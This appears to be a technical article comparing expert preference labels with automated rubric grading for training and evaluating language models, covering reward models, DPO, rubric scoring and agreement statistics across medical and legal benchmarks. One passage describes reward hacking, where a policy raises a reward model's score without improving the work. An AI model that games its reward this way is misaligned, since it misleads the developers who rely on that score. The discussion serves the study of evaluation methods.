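# Expert preference labels and automated rubric grading: which better tracks professional judgement, and how to compare them

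## Two ways to turn professional judgement into a training signal

Expert preference labels and automated rubric grading are two ways to judge AI models' answers to tasks that have no answer key. An expert preference label records which of two answers to the same task a professional thinks is better. In automated rubric grading, a language model checks a single answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, usually with weights, and a program adds up the marks. AI developers use both methods to test and train models on professional work such as legal memos, medical advice and financial analysis. Which method tracks professionals' judgement more closely is an open question, and the answer depends partly on how each one is built.

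A language model first learns to predict the next word from large amounts of text. Developers then refine it with feedback. The model writes answers, each answer gets a score, called the training signal, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In arithmetic or programming, a short script can compute the score by comparing the result with the known answer or running tests on the code.

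A memo on whether a client may end a contract can't be checked against a single correct text, because two competent lawyers would word it differently and both be right. The outcome of a case doesn't help much either. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, a comparison of the two methods on legal tasks, point out that a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win where the law plainly favours the client. So an expert or an automated grader has to read the text, and training needs thousands of these judgements, expressed as numbers or at least as orderings.

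### From choices to scores

Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives this as a core reason why preference labels work. The developer has a model produce two answers to the same prompt, and a professional picks the better one. The answers should come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because preferences between another model's answers transfer less well to the model being trained. In some interfaces, the professional also rates how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale of five or eight steps, though developers often keep only which answer was preferred for training.

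A pile of such choices is not yet a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results. It gives every answer a hidden strength $r$ and takes the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B to be

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

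If the two strengths are equal, the probability is one half. If seven lawyers out of ten prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the strengths is ln(7/3), about 0.85, since σ(0.85) is about 0.70.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' strengths. Adding 100 to every strength changes no prediction, so the scores have no zero point and no pass mark. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is better than the one it was compared with but may still be wrong. The formula also assumes that all judges share one scale, with some noise. If a litigator and a tax lawyer want different things from a memo, the formula treats their disagreement as noise.

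Lawyers cannot read every answer that a model writes during training, so the developer fits a reward model: a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. Fitting it means lowering the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

over all the collected pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. Suppose the reward model starts out giving the rejected answer 1.2 and the chosen one 0.4. The formula then puts a probability of only 0.31 on the choice that the lawyer in fact made, and the loss is 1.17. Training moves the two numbers until the chosen answer leads. At a lead of 1.0 the probability is 0.73 and the loss has dropped to 0.31.

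From then on the reward model stands in for the lawyers. The model in training, which the field calls the policy and writes as π, produces new answers, and reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, adjusts it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and β sets how strongly. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those the lawyers compared. On very different answers, the policy can raise the score without improving the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

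Direct preference optimisation gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, in which the reward and the best policy determine each other:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing except the probabilities under the policy and under its starting point:

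$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

Each update pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

### From criteria to scores

In the rubric route, the expert does the work at the start, by writing down what a good answer to a particular task must and must not contain. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,100 legal and financial tasks, 182 professionals wrote the tasks and 10 to 30 criteria for each. Every criterion has a nonzero whole-number weight between −10 and +10. The writer first picks one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then chooses the weight.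 Negative weights are for faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. A criterion should test one thing, allow only yes or no, and include everything a grader needs to mark it.

Experts need not write the criteria themselves. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft 7 to 20 criteria per task from a reference answer, so expert judgement enters through that answer instead.

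An automated grader, again a language model, then marks each criterion as met ($c_j = 1$) or not met ($c_j = 0$). With weights $w_j$, the score is

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j \max(w_j, 0)}.$$

*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal questions, uses this form. The denominator is the most points an answer could earn, so a perfect answer scores 1 regardless of the rubric's length. Faults subtract from the numerator, so the score can fall below zero. Akyürek and colleagues clip the averaged score to the range from 0 to 1, while *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, leaves scores unclipped because a floor at zero would hide the behaviour that the negative items are meant to detect.

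Gunjal and colleagues reword each fault as something to avoid ("The response avoids misinformation"), give it a positive weight, and divide by the sum of all weights. If the desirable points in a rubric weigh $P$ in total and the faults $N$, rewording turns a score of $S/P$ into $(S+N)/(P+N)$. Answers to the same task keep their order, but a blank answer now earns $N/(P+N)$ for avoiding every fault, whereas the *LexRubric* formula gives it zero.

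In training, the rubric score replaces $r(x, y)$ in the objective above. An answer key is a rubric with one criterion, that the final answer is correct. The grader can also receive the whole rubric and return one overall mark, which Gunjal and colleagues also tried. The developer then doesn't have to tune weights, but the score is no longer a fixed sum over the criteria.

### Two memos

In an invented case, a software supplier has a customer who has not paid. Under the contract, the supplier may terminate if the bill is still unpaid 30 days after a notice to pay, and notices must go by registered post. The supplier emailed its notice 20 days ago and asks its lawyers whether it can terminate now.

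Memo A's answer is no, because ten of the 30 days remain and terminating before they run out would put the supplier itself in breach. Its advice is to wait the ten days, then terminate, and claim interest on the unpaid bill.

Memo B's answer is no, because the contract requires 30 days from a valid notice and an emailed notice is not valid, so the period has not begun. Its advice is to send the notice again today by registered post. The next paragraph covers consumer protection law, which is irrelevant because both parties are businesses.

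| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the bill must stay unpaid for 30 days after notice | +9 | met | met |
| Concludes that the supplier may not terminate now | +8 | met | met |
| Warns that terminating too early would be a breach | +6 | met | not met |
| Mentions interest on the unpaid bill | +2 | met | not met |
| Discusses consumer law, which does not apply | −3 | not met | met |
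| Score | | 25/25 = 1.00 | 14/25 = 0.56 |

A practising lawyer picks memo B without much hesitation, because a client who follows memo A will terminate in ten days on a notice that never took effect, and so commit the breach it was trying to avoid.

The rubric's writer did not think of the email, so a memo earns nothing for raising it. The obvious fix is to add a sixth criterion, "notes that the emailed notice is invalid", at the maximum weight of +10, but memo A still leads by 25/35 to 24/35. If the rubric instead deducts 10 points for advising termination on the strength of the emailed notice, memo A leads by 15/25 to 14/25. Memo B comes out ahead only if both changes are made, and the drafting rules in *PRBench* forbid penalising an answer twice for the same mistake. Part of the problem is that adding up the points lets several routine ones outweigh a fatal one. Other weights would give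 a different result, but somebody has to foresee that the task needs them.

The lawyer's choice gets the important thing right, but the label records only the letter B. It doesn't record the lawyer's reason, the missing warning or the detour into consumer law. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as collapsing all criteria into a single comparison. From this one pair, a reward model could just as well learn to prefer memos that mention the post office. It needs many pairs in which such features vary separately before it can single out the point about valid notice.

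There is a reasonable case for accepting what either method loses. Yang and colleagues suggest that comparisons may keep more of what experienced practitioners recognise but find hard to list in advance, such as persuasive force or strategic sense. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, counters that real answers differ in which issues they address, and that rubrics capture those differences.

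### Who judges, and in what form

So far the professional has done the choosing and the model has done the marking. Nothing forces that pairing.

| Judge | Chooses between two answers | Marks one answer by a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | Expert preference label | Professional marks each criterion |
| Model | Automated grader picks the better answer | Automated rubric grading |

Yang and colleagues filled all four cells for the same 30 legal tasks. Some methods mix the cells. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), a model uses a rubric to compare two answers, repeats the comparison with the order swapped, and picks a winner only if both rounds agree. The form of the judgement also doesn't determine the training algorithm. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) includes methods that convert rubric marks into preference labels and train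 on them by direct preference optimisation.

The usual argument, however, sets expert preference labels against automated rubric grading, which are opposite corners of the table. Write $T$ for how closely a cell tracks professional judgement, on whatever agreement statistic a study uses. Then

$$T_{\text{prof, pair}} - T_{\text{model, rubric}} = \big(T_{\text{prof, pair}} - T_{\text{prof, rubric}}\big) + \big(T_{\text{prof, rubric}} - T_{\text{model, rubric}}\big).$$

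The first bracket is the effect of changing the form while a professional judges. The second is the effect of changing the judge while the form stays a rubric. A study that compares only expert preference labels with automated rubric grading measures only the sum of the two effects. The same sum could come from a large effect of form and no effect of judge, from the reverse, or from two effects of opposite sign that partly cancel. One could also split the difference using the model that compares pairs as the intermediate step. The shares might then come out differently, since a model may be good at one form and poor at the other.

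There is some reason to expect the choice between a human and a model judge to matter in itself. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels are consistent but have a lot of bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but does not reduce bias.

### Cost and auditing

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from a leading model costs less than a cent. Lawyers cost more than the average labeller. Yang and colleagues collected 3,069 judgements from attorneys, counting both rubric scores and choices, and value the attorneys' time at about $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgement. Expert rubrics cost even more per task. Chen and colleagues paid legal experts about $154,000 for three rounds of work on each of 872 tasks, or roughly $177 per task, enough to buy about eleven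 judgements at the attorneys' rate. But a rubric can be used to grade any number of answers from any model, whereas choices become less useful as the model being trained changes and its answers stop resembling the ones the lawyers compared.

Marking also takes compute. Gunjal and colleagues sample 16 answers to each prompt. With 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and a separate call to the grader for each criterion, marking those answers takes 112 to 320 calls every time the prompt comes up in training, compared with 16 passes through a reward model. Xie and colleagues looked for much smaller graders to reduce this compute.

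Rubrics are easier to audit than preference labels. A law firm that wants to know why memo B scored 0.56 can read the list of items, dispute a weight and have a single item marked again. The grader in *MA-Bench* has to quote evidence for each item it lists as failed. A reward model's score has no parts to inspect, and rankings built from many choices are hard to break down afterwards. However, automated rubric grading's low cost and its audit trail have different sources. It is cheap to run because the judge is a model, which could also choose between two answers cheaply. The audit trail comes from the rubric, so a professional who marks by rubric leaves the same trail.

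## Measuring agreement with professionals

Measuring $T$, how closely a method tracks professional judgement, requires a reference standard (the judgements treated as correct) and a statistic for comparing the method's judgements with that standard. The choice of either can change which method ranks higher.

### Whose judgement

One expert's view is the cheapest reference standard, but experts differ, in some fields by a lot. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, cites a study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of marks lay within one point of the answer's mean. A method that reproduced one grader's marks perfectly would often differ from the other graders' marks by several points.

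Taking a panel's majority vote reduces the effect of disagreement among experts. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses the majority vote of three senior physicians on each criterion. The result is the same whether the panel was unanimous or split two to one, so a grader that agrees with a dissenting physician is penalised as much as one that contradicts all three. Nagl and colleagues prefer to keep all the expert marks and test whether a grader differs from the experts more than they differ from one another. This better reflects how the profession grades, but a grader can pass easily when the experts disagree widely.

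Unusually harsh or lenient physicians account for little of the disagreement in HealthBench, a benchmark in which physicians check AI answers to health questions against criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of the physicians' marks. Stable differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variance in the marks, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%. Dropping the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so choosing physicians more carefully would probably not reduce disagreement much.

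A study can also use a later outcome instead of opinion, such as whether the client won or the patient recovered. Clients and patients care more about these outcomes than about anyone's opinion of the work, but outcomes are different from professional judgement.

### The circularity problem

In the two-memo example, the practising lawyer prefers memo B, while the rubric gives memo A 1.00 and memo B 0.56. The preference label is right if lawyers' preferences are the reference standard, and the rubric is right if the standard is a lawyer's marks on that rubric. Yang and colleagues argue that this problem arises because each method is itself a definition of quality, and so cannot also be the standard for judging a rival definition. When preferences are the standard, preference labels keep their advantage even if different lawyers supply the two, because both lawyers compare whole texts and so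 share any bias towards length or polish that such comparisons produce.

Researchers have tried three ways around this. One is to measure how consistent the raters are under each method, without an outside standard. But raters can agree because they all respond to the same surface feature, and a grader that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found two automated graders that had a repeat reliability above 0.95 but also favoured answers for their position. One position won more than 60% of the time, although every pair appeared in both orders.

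Outside outcomes, such as whether a brief wins its case, avoid that problem, but a strong brief can still lose on bad facts. Yang and colleagues note that a method that predicted case outcomes well might only be reflecting the strength of those facts. Outcomes are most trustworthy for tasks with checkable answers, where developers least need either method.

The remaining option is to build answers that differ in quality and count how often each method recovers the intended order. A method can then score well by tracking something else that changes with quality. In 99.3% of Yang and colleagues' pairs, the answer built to be better was also longer. The approaches have different weaknesses, so a result that holds under two of them deserves more trust than one that holds under only one.

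### Marks on single criteria

Most studies of rubric grading compare marks criterion by criterion. Raw agreement, $p_o$, is the share of marks on which the grader and the reference standard agree. It means little without the share of criteria that were met. Physicians in HealthBench marked 77.0% of criteria as met, so a grader that always answers "met" would agree with them 77% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

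$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = m_1 m_2 + (1 - m_1)(1 - m_2),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the shares of criteria that each rater marks as met. For the grader that always answers "met", $p_e = 0.77 \times 1 + 0.23 \times 0 = 0.77$. That equals its raw agreement, so its kappa is 0.

Real physicians do better than that, though the difference is barely visible in raw agreement. HealthBench physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so they agreed on 77.5%. If two raters agree that often and each mark 77% of criteria as met, their expected chance agreement is $p_e = 0.77^2 + 0.23^2 = 0.646$, and their kappa is $(0.775 - 0.646)/(1 - 0.646)$, or about 0.36.

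Macro F1 deals with the imbalance differently. For each of the two marks $c$, "met" and "not met", one counts the grader's true positives, false positives and false negatives, and then averages:

$$F1_c = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad \text{macro F1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F1_{\text{met}} + F1_{\text{not met}}\right).$$

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so both marks count equally however rare one of them is. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses it for this reason. The grader that always answers "met" has an F1 of $154/177 = 0.87$ on "met" and 0 on "not met", so its macro F1 is about 0.44.

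| Grader, where 77% of criteria are met | Raw agreement | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 77.0% | 0 | 0.44 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 50.0% | 0 | 0.46 |
| A second physician | 77.5% | 0.36 | 0.68 |

The second physician's raw agreement is half a point higher than that of a grader that reads nothing, but kappa and macro F1 both separate the two clearly. The useful range of macro F1 starts at around 0.45 here rather than at zero, so a score of 0.7 is less impressive than it sounds. The starting point changes with the share of criteria met.

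Kappa also depends on the share of criteria met. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, reports that two physicians agreed on 75.6% of marks, slightly less often than the pair in the table, yet their kappa was higher, at 0.51. The formula implies that chance agreement was about 50% in their data, compared with 65% in the example. Comparing kappas from two benchmarks is therefore risky without checking how many criteria were met in each. Comparing kappa from some studies with raw agreement from others is also risky. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, gives a median raw agreement of 0.83 over 13 studies and a median kappa of 0.78 over ten, but the small gap between those medians does not measure the effect of chance.

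Neither statistic accounts for the content of a criterion, so a missed allergy warning and a missed greeting each count as one disagreement. An overall figure can also hide low agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which deals with answers to users who show signs of psychosis, reports an overall kappa of 0.74 between the majority vote of three models and the human consensus, but the kappa on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

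### Ties and larger panels

Judges of pairs often want to call a tie. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a benchmark of office work in 44 occupations, give half credit for near misses. A judgement is 1 if the model's work is better than a human professional's, 0 if it is worse and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between a human judgement $H$ and a grader's judgement $A$ is the average of

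$$1 - |H - A|, \qquad H, A \in \{0, 0.5, 1\}.$$

A grader that always answers "tie" is never more than half a point from the expert's answer, so it scores at least 50%. If experts call a share $t$ of the pairs ties, it scores $0.5 + 0.5t$. A grader that picks winners by tossing a coin averages 50% whatever the experts answer, so always answering "tie" scores higher if experts call any pairs ties. Patwardhan and colleagues report 65.7% agreement between their automated grader and experts, and 70.8% between experts. Both figures are modest, given that coin tossing averages 50%. If the experts had called 31% of pairs ties, always answering "tie" would have scored 65.5%, about the same as the automated grader.

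Dropping ties also inflates a grader's measured agreement. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human verdicts, Norman and colleagues found 85% raw agreement but a kappa of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains only part of the drop, because with two equally common verdicts 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure excludes every pair that the humans called a tie, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

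Krippendorff's alpha handles ordered judgements and any number of raters:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the average distance between two raters' judgements of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between two judgements drawn at random from the whole pool. Patwardhan and colleagues do not use kappa or alpha because their judgements are ordered, but alpha can account for order through the choice of distance. Suppose 40% of judgements favour the model, 40% the human and 20% neither. With $|H - A|$ as the distance, $D_e$ is 0.48. If experts agree 70.8% of the time, $D_o$ is 0.292 and alpha is about 0.39.

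On a large sample, alpha and kappa are nearly equal when two raters use "met" equally often, but they differ when one rater is more lenient. The grader that always answers "met" has a kappa of 0 but an alpha of about −0.13, because alpha pools both raters' marks before calculating chance agreement and so counts the difference in leniency as disagreement. Alpha has two weaknesses. It depends on the choice of distance measure, and one unusual rater in a large panel hardly changes it.

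### Scores and severity

Whole answers usually get a score, and many studies then report a correlation. Pearson's $r$ measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order. If $d_i$ is the difference between the ranks that two raters give to answer $i$, and no ranks are tied, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, is the share of pairs that both raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Rank correlations are coarse on short lists. With three answers, Spearman's correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

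Pearson and rank correlations don't show whether one grader is harsher than another. Pearson's formula subtracts each rater's mean from their scores, and ranks do not change when every score falls by the same amount. Suppose a professional gives five German law exams 4, 5, 6, 9 and 12 points, and a grader gives them 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9. These correlations all equal 1, but the pass mark is 4, so the professional passes all five candidates and the grader fails three.

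The average of $J - H$, the grader's score minus the human's, measures the grader's severity. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports it as signed bias, alongside the mean absolute error, which is the average of $|J - H|$. Both are needed because errors in opposite directions cancel in the signed bias. The main grader in Nagl and colleagues' study had a signed bias of −0.01 on a 100-point scale but a mean absolute error of 10.8 points. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) uses a Bland-Altman plot, which sets each difference against the average of the two scores and so also reveals a grader that is harsh only on strong work.

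Intraclass correlation brings severity into a single coefficient. It splits the variance of the scores into real differences between the works ($\sigma_r^2$), differences in severity between raters ($\sigma_c^2$) and everything else ($\sigma_v^2$). There are two versions:

$$ICC_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_v^2}, \qquad ICC_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_v^2}.$$

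With variances of 9, 6 and 3, consistency is 0.75 and agreement is 0.50. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both because a gap between them is a sign of systematic bias. The coefficient also depends on how varied the works are. If $\sigma_r^2$ were 3 instead of 9, consistency would drop to 0.50 even though the raters were no worse. The coefficient is also higher for the average of several raters than for a single rater. Nagl and colleagues report 0.84 for the average of their reviewers, with three reviews per solution, which corresponds to about 0.64 for a single reviewer.

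How much a grader's severity matters depends on how the ratings are used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes that differences in severity between raters do little harm when the aim is to pick the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but a lot when there is a fixed cut-off. In training, a uniformly harsh grader does no harm, because adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy maximises the objective given earlier. But if the grader is harsher on one style of answer, the policy learns to avoid that style.

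### From marks to rankings

A grader can agree with an expert on most criteria and still rank whole answers in the wrong order. Suppose a rubric has one criterion worth 10 points and nine worth 2 points each. By the expert's marks, answer X meets the 10-point criterion and six of the others, for 22 points, while answer Y meets only the nine 2-point criteria, for 18. If the grader matches 19 of the expert's 20 marks but wrongly marks X as failing the 10-point criterion, X drops to 12 points and ranks below Y, despite 95% agreement.

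Such reversals happen more easily than it seems, because many criteria don't separate two answers. Yang and colleagues compared the marks of answers created at different quality levels, and in about three-quarters of the comparisons both answers earned the same points on the criterion. The order of the answers depends on the remaining quarter, so errors there affect it far more than one would expect from the average.

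Errors on individual criteria can also cancel out in a ranking of models. Hisada and colleagues graded 18 models with two versions of their rubrics, a machine translation and one that physicians had adapted to Japanese medicine. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.817, so 14 of the 153 pairs of models changed order. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% from grading noise alone. The translated rubrics would be good enough for a developer choosing between models, but not for someone who wanted to know whether a particular piece of advice was safe in Japan.

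### What matching the experts leaves open

The usual benchmark for an automated grader is agreement between experts. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), for example, screens models by correlation, then calls a model human-like if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human-human average of 0.801. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* accepts a grader if its macro F1 reaches the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their mean. Smaller samples give wider intervals, so a grader can pass the interval test just because the study was small.

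Expert-expert agreement is also a lower standard for a grader than it seems. Suppose that each criterion has a right answer and that physicians miss it independently at the same rate. If two physicians agree 77.5% of the time, each is wrong about 13% of the time, and a faultless grader would agree with a physician 87% of the time. A grader that agrees with a physician 77.5% of the time makes about as many errors as one physician, if its errors are independent of theirs, but the agreement rate doesn't show where those errors fall.

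A grader can agree with physicians as often as they agree with each other and still miss serious errors. For example, two physicians might check 1,000 answers and disagree on 225, but agree that ten others fail to tell a patient to call an ambulance. If a grader misses all ten and disagrees with each physician on 215 of the rest, its agreement with each is 77.5%, the same as theirs with each other. If its other errors lean slightly towards strictness, it also marks the same share of criteria as met and has the same kappa. A second and third physician would probably catch what one had overlooked, whereas running the grader three times would most likely repeat the mistake. In practice the fault would be even harder to spot, because HealthBench physicians disagree on 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals, slightly more than on cases in general.

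Small systematic errors can produce a false result even when agreement is respectable. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, averaged the scores of six models on 860 student essays about four topics. Agreement with trained raters was respectable, with a kappa of 0.66, weighted to penalise larger gaps more. On a five-point scale, the models' scores were 0.17 points lower for essays on distance learning than for those on positive attitudes (p = 0.0003), but the trained raters' scores showed no significant difference between the topics. In a constructed example with an intraclass correlation of 0.83, a grader's bias towards longer answers hid a real improvement of 1.5 points out of 25, because the improved answers were shorter.

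Arawjo's simulations suggest that higher agreement does not always reduce the risk of false findings. For scores on a rating scale, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, presumably because a bias of a given size is easier to detect when there is less noise. For met-or-not-met marks, a higher kappa did reduce the risk, but at 0.81 the rate of false findings was still about 37%, compared with 5% for a sound test.

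Agreement measured on one kind of answer may not hold for another. In Nagl and colleagues' study, the main grader passed a test for replacing a human grader when the solutions were written by people, but failed it when they were written by models.

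## Agreement studies in medicine, law, finance and office work

Most studies that compare automated graders with professionals come from teams that built a benchmark and had to justify its grader. Professionals and the model both apply the benchmark's rubric to a sample of answers, and the team compares their marks. The result means little unless the team also reports how often the professionals agree with each other, and *SoK* found that studies of legal grading rarely report this.

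### Health advice

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, set the pattern for many later rubric benchmarks. According to *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. In examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), one answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

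In OpenAI's own test, the HealthBench grader, GPT-4.1, scored a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' marks. Borgohain and Mariathas note that macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 randomly chosen examples, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 and the physicians 0.681. GPT-4.1 therefore matches a physician's marks about as well as a second physician does, and far better than a grader that always answers "met", which would score about 0.44.

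However, the physicians in this test marked answers against only 34 general criteria that recur across many conversations, whereas physicians wrote most of the benchmark's 48,562 criteria for one conversation each. A specific criterion, such as whether an answer mentions antibiotics and viruses, is probably easier to check than a general one, so GPT-4.1 may do better on the specific criteria, but the test does not measure this. Agnoli and colleagues still had to rely on the test when they used GPT-4.1 to mark 41,180 criteria on Google's AI-written search summaries, because their own coders had no clinical expertise.

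In April 2026 OpenAI released a follow-up, HealthBench Professional. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.4 beat physicians on it. The new benchmark uses GPT-5.4 as its grader, so the agreement figures for GPT-4.1 don't apply, and GPT-5.4 was grading its own answers.

### Why physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed marks from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer checked against one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Stable differences between physicians explain 2.4% of the variance in the marks, and 81.8% remains unexplained after also accounting for differences between criteria.

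Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% remainder as disagreement that depends on the particular case, but their statistical model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes real differences between answers that both physicians noticed. The two parts can be roughly separated. With 77% of marks "met", the variance of a mark is 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.177. The variance between physicians marking the same case is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.113, which is 64% of the total. Subtracting the 2.4% for stable differences between physicians leaves about 61% for case-specific disagreement. The other 21 points of the 81.8% are differences between answers on which the physicians agree.

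Even at 61%, case-specific disagreement is by far the largest component, and it is hard to predict. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed detectably in how often physicians disagreed. A statistical model that used the wording of the criterion, the length of the answer and similar features could barely tell disputed cases from the rest (an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance). Developers therefore can't easily predict which cases need a second physician.

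Missing information is the clearest cause of disagreement that Borgohain and Mariathas found. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user had left out relevant details or phrased the question ambiguously, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. The rate was only 13.4% where the medicine itself was unsettled, possibly because physicians agree that a question is open and on how an answer should handle it. When details are missing, each physician has to guess what kind of patient is asking.

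Borgohain and Mariathas also conclude that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. Physicians disagreed on 38.5% of cases among answers with fewer than half their marks "met", compared with 1.9% among answers with nearly all marks "met". But quality and disagreement were measured from the same marks, so a middling score partly implies disagreement by arithmetic. When they left the case in question out of the quality measure, the pattern remained but explained only about 3% of the variation. Borderline quality probably matters, but much less than it appears to from the raw percentages.

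For a developer who buys one physician's mark per case, all this means that more than one mark in five would have come out differently with another physician. Having more physicians mark each case would make the result more reliable. If a single mark has a reliability of $R_1$, the average of $k$ marks has a reliability of

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}.$$

The kappa of about 0.36 for a pair of HealthBench physicians can serve as $R_1$, the reliability of a single physician's rating. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three physicians' ratings then has a reliability of 0.63, and reaching 0.80 takes seven physicians. Filling in the missing details of the conversation would cost less than adding physicians, but it would reduce only some of the disagreement.

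No physician in the data marked the same case twice, so we also can't tell how often physicians would disagree with their own earlier marks. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of pathologists who looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For samples with atypia, a borderline finding, a pathologist repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians marking AI answers are similarly inconsistent, some of the disagreement between two physicians comes from each one's own inconsistency.

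### Scores for clinical reasoning

Physicians in HealthBench give yes-or-no marks. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) collected 9,217 scores from seven published studies in which 11 physicians had graded answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. They then had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 score answers using only the published rubrics.

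| Task | Physicians with each other | Best of the three models with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on managing patients | 95% | 84% (Claude) |
| Published diagnostic puzzles | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Emergency-department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Teaching cases | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Long diagnostic cases on a 19-point rubric | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |

The models fell short of the agreement between physicians on the two tasks where physicians agreed most, and matched or exceeded it on the other three. Five tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but one is plausible, because agreement between physicians is easier to match when they often disagree than when they nearly always agree and a grader has to detect what they are all seeing. If this is right, a grader that matches expert-expert agreement on a contested task may still do worse than an expert on a clear one.

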